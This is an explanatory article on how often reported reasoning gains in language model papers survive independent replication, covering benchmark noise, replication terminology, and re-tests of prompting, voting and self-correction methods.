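# How often reported reasoning gains in language model papers survive independent replication

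## What a reported gain is and what it means for one to survive

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Researchers test how well it reasons by giving it problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics, science and logic. Since 2022, many papers have proposed ways to make models solve more of these problems, such as rewording the question, combining several answers, or further training. A typical paper gives two scores on the same test, one with the proposed method and one without it (the baseline). The reported gain is the difference between the two scores. In an independent replication, people outside the original team try to obtain the same gain.

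A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. The seed, a number that the user can set, fixes the random choices in a run. Many teams make the score steadier by attempting every question k times and averaging the results, which gives avg@k, an estimate of pass@1. Pass@k is more lenient because it counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a one-in-four chance on every question has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 open reasoning models whose pass@1 scores were based on anywhere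 from one to 64 attempts per question.

Prompting changes the input but not the model, for instance by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on worked answers, often written by a stronger model. S1.1-7B, for example, is a model from Alibaba's Qwen family trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. DeepScaleR-1.5B was made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One paper's baseline is often another paper's proposed method, so a gain means little unless the reader knows which model it was measured against.

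### The test sets and the standard error of a score

Four mathematics benchmarks recur in this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary school students. It has 30 questions a year, and AIME'24 refers to the 2024 questions. AMC'23 consists of 40 questions from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, an easier contest that precedes AIME. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems selected from a larger collection. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all word problems that require only primary school arithmetic.

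| Test set | Questions | Worth of one question (points) | Standard error at 30% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

The standard error in the last column says how far a score typically lies from the one that the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula

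SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. It treats the answers as independent and assumes one attempt at each question. With p = 0.3 and n = 30 the result is 0.084, or 8.4 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) to either side, so a score of 30% on AIME is compatible with a true ability anywhere from 14% to 46%.

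Even this interval is somewhat too optimistic for short tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve, and a 30-question test has few observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of test results with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also wrongly gives an error of zero when a model answers every question correctly. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that behaves better near 0% and 100%. For 29 correct answers out of 30, the usual interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%, while the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%.

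Scores that high are now common. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) compared recent models on 30 AIME problems, and many of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved between 26 and 29. A method applied to a model that already solves 28 can add at most two, and if two answers change, they will both change in the same direction about half the time by chance. Gains on AIME can therefore show up only in weaker models, and most of the replicated papers do concern small ones.

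### Noise that more runs remove and noise that they do not

A score is uncertain for two separate reasons. The model might have answered the same questions differently on another run, and the test might have contained other questions. Miller writes the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, as

Var = ( V<sub>questions</sub> + V<sub>answers</sub> / K ) / n

V<sub>questions</sub> is how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, V<sub>answers</sub> is how much repeated attempts at one question differ, and K is the number of attempts per question. More attempts (more seeds) shrink only the V<sub>answers</sub> term, which is divided by K. Shrinking the V<sub>questions</sub> term takes more questions. In Miller's worked example, difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never solves to questions it always solves. Two attempts per question cut the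 variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repetition can help much less on real tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the one whose results varied most. The runs used a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are). Repetition probably helps more at the higher temperatures usual for reasoning models.

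*STEPS* (2026) shows the effect of test size with intervals for one model trained by reinforcement learning, computed by redrawing the questions at random many times. The intervals were 96.0% to 98.5% on MATH-500, 92.2% to 99.4% on AMC'23, and 62.7% to 89.4% on AIME'24.

Pooling all the runs, as though three attempts at 30 questions were 90 different questions, gives an interval that is too narrow for a claim about mathematics problems in general. *KACE* (2026), a paper on a method for choosing what context a model receives with a mathematics problem, reports such an interval, 50% to 71%, from three seeds on AIME'25 with 20, 19 and 16 correct answers. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, with five runs, pooled intervals were about half as wide as such a claim requires.

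Noise from the choice of questions is less of a problem for gains than for single scores. The baseline and the new method answer the same questions, and those that are hard for one are mostly hard for the other, so this noise partly cancels when the scores are compared. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for a model that solves half of the 164 programming questions in HumanEval. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, they must differ by 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing them question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that, after pairing, the noise between attempts was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Extra seeds therefore help more when measuring a gain than when measuring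 a single score, though the number of questions still limits how small a gain can be detected.

When a paper makes only one attempt per question, as many do, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the gain is about as large as that of a single score. On AIME, at 30% accuracy, a gain would have to be about 16 points, or five questions, for its confidence interval to exclude zero. For a 5-point gain to meet that standard, the test would need around 320 questions.

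### Four ways to repeat a result

The words for repeating a study vary between fields. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers and found eight different concerns under that label. Following the Association for Computing Machinery, they use "reproducibility" when another team uses the original code and data, and "replicability" when another team uses different code or data. In the social sciences, by contrast, reproducibility means repeating the same analysis on the same data, and replicability means testing the same question on new data, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For language models, it is more useful to state which parts of a study the second team repeats.

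Re-evaluation is the easiest check. A second team downloads the released model and tests it under its own setup, without any new training. Often this is the only check possible, because models are commonly released without their training code, one of three common cases in machine learning that Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) list in *Position*. If the model falls short of its published score, that score depended on the original test setup or on a lucky run. Setup alone can change results a great deal. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested several models on ARC, a set of school science questions, using two common ways of presenting the choices. Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points in one format and by 29.6 in the other. Neither a failed nor a successful re-evaluation shows whether the training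 method works. A model may pass because the original team released the best of several training runs, a practice that Hicsonmez and colleagues suspect is behind some results that nobody can repeat, or because its training data included the test questions.

Retraining means running the training method again and testing the resulting model. It includes the variation between training runs, which re-testing a single model cannot reveal. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses the term "statistical replicability" for a result's ability to hold when incidental details like the random seed change. If several retrained models fall short of the reported gain, the original run was probably lucky, or the published recipe leaves something out. One failed retraining is weak evidence, because that run may have been unlucky.

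In reimplementation the second team works from the paper alone and writes its own code. Edward Raff tried this with 255 machine learning papers published between 1984 and 2017, and described the results in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). He counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and 63.5% of the papers met that mark. Where the original authors helped, the figure was 85%, as Hicsonmez and colleagues report. A failed reimplementation can come from a false result, an incomplete description or a mistake by the second team, and the effect of the authors' help suggests that incomplete descriptions account for a good part. (It may also be that authors of sound papers are readier to answer letters.)

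Conceptual replication tests the same claim with other models, questions or wording. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested five claims about prompts this way, using six models and 150 hand-checked questions from each of five benchmarks. Failures of this kind are the hardest to interpret. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, point out that any replication can fail because the original finding was false, because the replication missed a real effect, or because the effect holds only under conditions that the second study did not meet. They illustrate the third possibility with Otto Loewi's discovery that nerves signal chemically. Others could not repeat his experiment on frog hearts until they learned that he had used winter frogs and they had used summer frogs. A prompt that helped the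 models of 2022 but does nothing for those of 2024 may be a similar case. Nosek and Errington would call a study a replication only if a negative result would lower confidence in the original claim. Many conceptual replications do not qualify, because a failure shows only where the claim stops applying.

### Retention, and three tests of survival

How much of a gain remains is a simple ratio:

retention = replicated gain / reported gain

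Shrinkage is one minus retention. If a paper reports a gain of 10 points and a replication finds 4, retention is 0.4 and shrinkage is 0.6. Retention can exceed 1, and it is negative when the method lowers the score in the replication. Retention is unreliable when the reported gain is small. A gain of 3.3 points on AIME is one question, so a difference of one question in the replication can change retention from 0 to 1.

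A ratio does not say whether a gain has survived, and there is more than one reasonable standard for that. *Replicability and replication in the humanities* ranks the senses in which two studies can agree, from the same direction, through a similar size of effect, to similar statistical evidence as well. For reasoning gains, three tests cover the ground:

- The direction test: the replicated gain has the same sign as the reported one.
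- The noise test: the 95% interval of the replicated gain excludes zero.
- The half test: retention is at least 0.5.

In the invented cases below, a paper reports a baseline of 40% and a score of 50% with its method, a gain of 10 points.

| Replication | Baseline | With the method | Gain (95% interval) | Retention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter marking | 32 | 42 | 10 (6 to 14) | 1.0 | Passes all three tests |
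| Better-run baseline | 50 | 50 | 0 (−4 to 4) | 0 | Fails all three |
| Long test | 41 | 45 | 4 (1 to 7) | 0.4 | Fails the half test only |
| Short test | 42 | 48 | 6 (−3 to 15) | 0.6 | Fails the noise test only |

Stricter marking lowers the method's score from 50% to 42% and the baseline's by the same 8 points, so the gain is unchanged, even though the method's lower score looks like a failed replication. Running the baseline properly raises the unmodified model's score to 50%, the same as the method's, so the gain disappears. The method's score still matches the published 50%, so anyone who checked only that number would report a successful replication.

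The long test shows a real gain, though smaller than reported. The short test shows no detectable gain, but its interval is wide enough to include both zero and the full 10 points, so the replication has settled very little. The comparisons in *KACE* are similarly limited. Its method beat every alternative on AIME'25, but the paper says of the margins that "none is conclusive" with 30 questions.

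How often a field's results appear to replicate can depend on the test used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Thirteen measures of success, applied to overlapping sets of those papers, gave success rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. The highest rate came from a measure that pools the original data with the new data, so the original result counts towards its own confirmation. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant effect in the original pattern, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell by 58%, from 0.25 to 0.10.

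Some of that drop was to be expected, because the project repeated only positive findings, which are more likely than other findings to have benefited from luck. The same selection effect, known as the winner's curse, applies to reasoning papers, so even a sound method will tend to have a retention somewhat below 1 when it is replicated. The half test allows for this, but its exact threshold is a convention, and 0.4 or 0.6 would be just as easy to defend.

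## Prompting methods: large claims from 2022 and what later tests found

Prompting methods are the easiest reasoning methods to re-test, because they need no training and often consist of a single sentence. Four of them became well known in 2022 and 2023 for large reported gains. Newer models have long since replaced the models tested in those papers, and other teams have had several years to check the results.

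### Four methods and their first results

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. At first, this took several worked examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". ("Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no examples.) The model writes its reasoning, then receives it back followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program extracts the answer from the model's reply. In the baseline, a similar phrase came directly after the question, which pushed the model to answer immediately.

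With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Kojima and colleagues reported no gain on commonsense questions and roughly unchanged scores on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems.

EmotionPrompt adds an emotional appeal to the end of the prompt. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven such appeals, including "This is very important to my career". They tested these with six models on 24 fairly easy tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

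*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has a model first write a description of an expert suited to the question, beginning for instance "You are a physicist specialized in atomic structure", and then answer with that description placed before the question. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers written by GPT-3.5 and preferred the expert version in 48.5% of cases and the plain version in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and a judge may prefer a longer answer even if it is no more correct. The comparison measured the apparent quality of answers to general requests, so the paper did not show a gain in reasoning accuracy.

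A Re-Reading prompt contains the question, the words "Read the question again:", and the question a second time. A language model processes text from left to right, so on the first pass it processes the opening of a word problem before the sentence that says what to find. On the second pass, it already has the whole problem. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports mostly small gains across 112 experiments on 14 datasets. Without chain-of-thought, text-davinci-003, the older of the paper's two main models, gained an average of 3.8 points on arithmetic.

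### The replication of 2024

Vaugrante and colleagues re-tested all four methods in June 2024. They also tested a fifth claim, that models answer worse when the user seems uneducated, and found no such effect. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. The benchmarks covered everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), questions that need several unstated steps (StrategyQA), arithmetic (NumGLUE), school science (ScienceQA) and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (the Cognitive Reflection Test). They picked the questions by hand because many benchmark questions are faulty. In CommonsenseQA, for example, 10.9% had punctuation errors.

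The team set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word. They graded most answers with fixed rules, used GPT-4o for those the rules could not settle, and double-checked by hand.

| Method | Original claim | Average change in 2024 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | +36%, by the replicators' count | 0 points | 0.80 |
| EmotionPrompt | +115% (relative) on BIG-Bench | +1 point | 0.74 |
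| ExpertPrompting | GPT-4 preferred it, 48.5% to 23% | +1 point | 0.21 |
| Re-Reading | +2.7 points, by the replicators' count | Clear gain for the Llama 3 models only | Below 0.05 for each Llama 3 model |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. The 36% is an average over benchmarks and models. For text-davinci-002 alone, the average gain across the twelve datasets in Kojima and colleagues' main results is 27 percentage points.

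Chain-of-thought did best on the arithmetic questions, where it added 2.8 points across the six models (p = 0.18). Across the 30 model-benchmark pairs, the changes ranged from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 11.3, both for the larger Llama 3. Only the loss was reported as significant, and with 30 comparisons, one or two such results should occur by chance.

Only Re-Reading gave a positive result. If the Llama 3 models were right about 80% of the time, the test statistics correspond to gains of roughly 7 to 9 points, more than the original paper claimed. No other model improved by more than 2 points. That includes GPT-3.5, for which the original paper had reported gains in most experiments.

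How much could this study have detected? At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin on a difference between two scores from one benchmark's 150 questions is

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 150 ) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. One model on one benchmark could therefore reveal a gain like the one Kojima and colleagues found on GSM8K, but had little chance of revealing a gain of 3 points. For all 4,500 answers together (six models, 750 questions) the margin is about 1.7 points. That figure is approximate, since it treats six models' answers to one question as unrelated, and a question-by-question comparison would probably have narrowed it. Even so, an average gain anywhere near 36 points on these questions is out of the question.

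The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Two of the five benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, are the commonsense sets on which Kojima and colleagues reported no gain, so a null result there agrees with the original. NumGLUE is the closest match to the arithmetic tests behind the large claims. Its 95% interval is about −1 to 7 points, which is consistent with a modest gain but not with the original gains of 30 or 60 points.

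The replication of ExpertPrompting followed the original method even less closely. In the published example, the role is a general helper ("You simplify complicated ideas into something easy to understand"), whereas the original method would have written a description of an expert for that particular question. The replication measured accuracy, which the original had not. Its null result counts against the popular belief that expert roles make models more accurate, but not against the original finding about GPT-4's preferences.

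Vaugrante and colleagues also misread the Re-Reading paper when they criticise it for using only 112 tasks. The figure 112 is the number of experiments, each of which covered a whole dataset.

### How 115% became 4%

Before running any experiments on EmotionPrompt, Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated its gain from the published results. Li and colleagues had reported two scores, one averaged over all eleven sentences and one that took the best sentence for each task. When Vaugrante and colleagues used the average, the gain on BIG-Bench fell from 115% to 4.42%, and the gain over all the benchmarks was 2.58%.

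The published table shows where the 115% came from. Its scores use a BIG-Bench scale on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance.

| Prompts on BIG-Bench | No emotional sentence | Average of the eleven | Best for each task | Gain, average | Gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4% | 17% |
| Written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

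The mean of 17% and 213% is 115%. Averaging the four sets of Instruction Induction results in the same way gives exactly the 8.00% that the paper reports for that collection, so Li and colleagues almost certainly calculated both headline figures this way.

Taking the best of eleven emotional sentences for each task raised the figure because the paper chose them using the same scores it reported. With eleven tries, some sentence will do well on each task by luck. Using the average instead lowers the figure from 115% to 61%. The rest of the drop comes from leaving out the prompts written by a program. Those prompts scored so low that a rise of a few points more than tripled their score. Even with the best emotional sentence for each task, they did worse than the human-written prompts without one.

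For human-written prompts, the average gains were 0.33 and 2.05 points in the two Instruction Induction settings and 0.45 points on BIG-Bench. The replication's change of about 1 point is therefore consistent with the original data and contradicts only the headline claim. The improvement was also less consistent than Li and colleagues said. GPT-4's score on Instruction Induction without examples, averaged over the emotional sentences, fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

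### Did the chain-of-thought gain expire?

For chain-of-thought, by contrast, nothing in the original data suggests that the arithmetic gains were an accident of selection. The best defence of the original result is that it was true of the models of 2022, and that later training made the prompt unnecessary. Developers now train models on large numbers of worked solutions, and the models write out steps unasked, so an instruction to think step by step adds nothing. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect this themselves, and think the prompt would still have helped older models like GPT-3.

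The Re-Reading paper contains good evidence for this view, although it is about something else. It reports results for two OpenAI models on the same questions, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt.

| Test set | Model | Without chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | text-davinci-003 | 31.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiArith | ChatGPT (June 2023) | 97.8 | 95.5 |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-003 | 19.5 | 59.0 |
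| GSM8K | ChatGPT (June 2023) | 77.8 | 78.8 |

On MultiArith, a gain of 58 points became a loss of 2, even though the team, questions and software were the same. On some of these datasets, ChatGPT wrote out its steps even when the prompt did not ask for them. Xu, Tao and colleagues suggest that its training had included these datasets with worked solutions. If so, part of the high baseline may come from familiarity with the questions. The MultiArith baseline of 97.8% also left almost no room for improvement. GSM8K left plenty of room, but the gain there still fell from 39.5 points to 1.

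Comparing chain-of-thought with an immediate answer shows how much the intermediate steps help a newer model. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers, each between chain-of-thought and a direct answer. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

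They then ran 14 models of the time on 20 datasets themselves, with baseline prompts that told the model to give its answer immediately. The pattern was the same, with gains as large as 66.9 points on GSM8K. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the output. (Writing out steps also takes more computation than a direct answer, and Sprague and colleagues did not correct for that.)

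These results are consistent with the null result of Vaugrante and colleagues, who let their models reason before answering. In mathematics, writing out the steps still helped 2024 models a great deal, but asking for the steps no longer made much difference, at least for models that already wrote them without being asked.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, first with the bare questions and then with "Let's think step by step" added.

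| Model | Bare question | With the sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 14.1 |

Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, tends to work through a problem without being asked to. Llama sometimes states an answer first and reasons afterwards. In one example it began with a wrong answer, reached the right number, and then returned to the wrong one. So the gain depends less on how recent a model is than on whether it already reasons before answering. A gain of 2.3 points on 1,319 questions is about the smallest that a simple comparison of two scores can distinguish from zero.

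The older form of the method, which uses worked examples, had become harmful for Mathstral. With examples from the dataset, the model never scored above 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score on the bare question. Papers often use this kind of prompt as their baseline, so a new method could appear to gain almost 10 points while doing no better than the bare question.

Some results from Vaugrante and colleagues count against the idea of absorption. GPT-3.5 often answered without reasoning in their tests, yet it did not gain significantly from the prompt. GPT-4o's answers grew from 531 to 931 characters on average, with almost no change in accuracy. But most of the questions were not mathematical, and earlier studies had also found that extra steps rarely helped on such questions.

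Some of the original gain also came from the prompt's format. Kojima and colleagues scored every dataset but one with two endings to the prompt. With an ending tailored to the question type, chain-of-thought raised StrategyQA from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plain ending "The answer is", the baseline was already 54.3% and chain-of-thought lowered it to 52.3%. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 12.7% means the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. The gains on GSM8K and MultiArith were nearly the same with either ending, so the format does not explain them.

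Format can matter as much in newer models. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 one worked example. It scored 3.0% when the marking program looked for the dataset's answer format and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model for its final number. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, likewise found that small changes in prompting and scoring could greatly change the same model's results.

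### Repetition, emotion and expert roles in newer models

Re-Reading has done better than the other two methods. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), a Google study, tested a similar method in which the whole prompt appears twice. The study used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and told them not to reason. Repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated text itself.

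Half of the 70 comparisons favoured repetition by design. Fourteen used tasks that the team had invented to show the effect, such as finding the 25th name in a list, and 21 put the answer options before the question. Even if repetition won all of these, it must also have won at least 12 of the other 35. The team's threshold for a win was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only one or two wins in 35 comparisons and about as many losses.

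When the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, the advantage nearly disappeared, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. Models may also have learned to do Re-Reading without being prompted. The original Re-Reading paper found that the method improved results even when added to chain-of-thought prompting, but it tested older models.

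Emotional wording has continued to make little difference. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks, with a sentence expressing one of six emotions placed before the questions. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, especially on GSM8K and medical exam questions, while results varied more on questions about social situations. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference.

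These sentences describe the user's mood, whereas most of those in EmotionPrompt encourage or pressure the model, so the study is only a loose replication. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) comes closer because it included encouragement. It reports changes in accuracy between −0.1% for angry additions and 2.2% for encouraging ones, both written by people. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to pick the most useful emotion for each question, and report more reliable gains from that. This is a new claim by the method's inventors and needs its own replication.

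The effect of expert roles depends on what is measured. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, even though the major developers' guidance often recommends them. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that they lowered accuracy on MMLU in all four subject groups. On MT-Bench, where a model grades open-ended answers, detailed expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories. This is consistent with the original ExpertPrompting result, in which GPT-4 also judged open-ended answers. Later readers added the claim that expert roles improve accuracy, and that claim has failed.

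### Prompting gains from one model generation to the next

If gains expire because models improve, they should shrink between an older and a newer model of the same family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested this in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, a partial replication of a 2025 study. They compared four kinds of prompt with a plain instruction on 218 Python programming tasks. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the gains shrank or turned into losses. Worked examples helped on both Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, as did a variant of chain-of-thought that also shows the model examples of wrong reasoning. Results for the Mistral models were mixed, and the newer model was also far larger (123 billion parameters against 7 billion), so the effects of generation and size cannot be separated. Gains therefore often expire, but not always, and all six models are from 2024 or earlier.

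A method can also become obsolete even if its gain can still be replicated. Mozumder (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, compared elaborate tools from software engineering papers with a single automatically written prompt given to a newer model. For 37% to 63% of the papers, the prompt beat a tool proposed only a year earlier. The original gains may still be real, because the tools might improve the newer model as well. But a team that takes a year to replicate such a method may confirm a gain that no longer matters in practice. Unlike "Let's think step by step", the methods that held up best gave the model additional insights about the problem, which a newer model could put to better use.

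## Sampling, self-correction and debate compared at equal cost

A reworded prompt still gives the model one attempt at each question, while other methods call the model several times and then combine or revise its answers. The papers that introduced these methods often used a single-attempt baseline, which mixes the effect of the method with the effect of making more attempts. A matched-budget comparison separates the two by giving both sides the same number of calls or tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes and generates, and that providers charge for).

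### How the methods work and what they cost

Self-consistency chooses an answer by vote. The model answers the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for its reasoning to vary. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and picks the most common one. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

In self-correction, the model answers a question, then reviews its answer following an instruction such as "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation". It then answers the question again with the review in its prompt.

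Multi-agent debate uses several copies of a model, called agents. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, it reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and updates its own answer. After the last round, a majority vote or, in some versions, a judge model determines the final answer.

| Method | Model calls per question |
|---|---|
| One answer | 1 |
| Self-consistency with k answers | k |
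| Self-correction with r rounds of review | 1 + 2r |
| Debate with N agents and R rounds, counting the first answers as a round | N × R |

Three agents debating for three rounds make nine calls, so the debate should be compared with a vote over at least nine separate answers. The debate still uses more tokens than a nine-answer vote, because its later calls include earlier answers in their input. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer 200. Nine separate answers use 9 × 300 = 2,700 tokens. In the debate, the first three answers use 900 tokens. Each of the six later calls also uses 900, for the question, three earlier answers and a new answer, which brings the debate's total to 6,300. A vote over 21 separate answers would use the same number of tokens.

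### The vote and its 17.9 points

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known gain. Taking a majority vote over 40 answers per question raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 also gained 17.9 points, while the much weaker UL2-20B gained only 3.2. The baseline was one answer at temperature 0, so voting required 40 times as many model calls.

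Other teams have found large gains with fewer answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that sampling nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the full GSM8K test set from 76.7% to 88.2%.

Majority voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a simple probability model in which each question has a fixed chance of being answered correctly. If that chance is 60%, a majority vote over nine answers is correct 73% of the time. If it is 40% and all the wrong answers agree, the vote is correct 27% of the time. When the wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do in arithmetic, the correct answer can win with well under half the votes.

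Newer models leave the vote less to do. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, from 20 answers at about 20 times the cost. With 250 questions, that is one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 answers. (A second model chose the most consistent answer, so this was not quite a plain vote.)

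Loo argues that the method has become wasteful, and on these tests it has. But a model that already scores 98% can gain at most 2 points. Voting removed four fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, compared with about two fifths of PaLM's in 2022. The number of errors is tiny, but nothing here suggests that voting has stopped working on questions that a model sometimes misses. Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly with more than 15 answers, and suggests that extra answers add noise, but a drop that small on a few hundred questions could easily be chance.

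Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports larger changes on 100 GSM8K questions. With five answers, GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash from 81% to 86%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. The baselines are implausibly low, since even the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues. Mehta's grading program took the last number in a response when it found no labelled answer, so it probably misread many correct solutions. The reported changes may therefore reflect differences in how well the program read the answers more than differences in the models' accuracy.

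### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early papers on self-correction reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues found that these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. If the first answer was right, the model did not revise it, so revision could not lower the score. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without access to the correct answers.

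| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised without being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The last column shows scores after two rounds of review, or five calls. Scores improve, as originally reported, only when the procedure uses the correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, random guessing with the same information would do nearly as well. Trying two of the other four options at random whenever an answer was wrong would fix half the errors on average, raising GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

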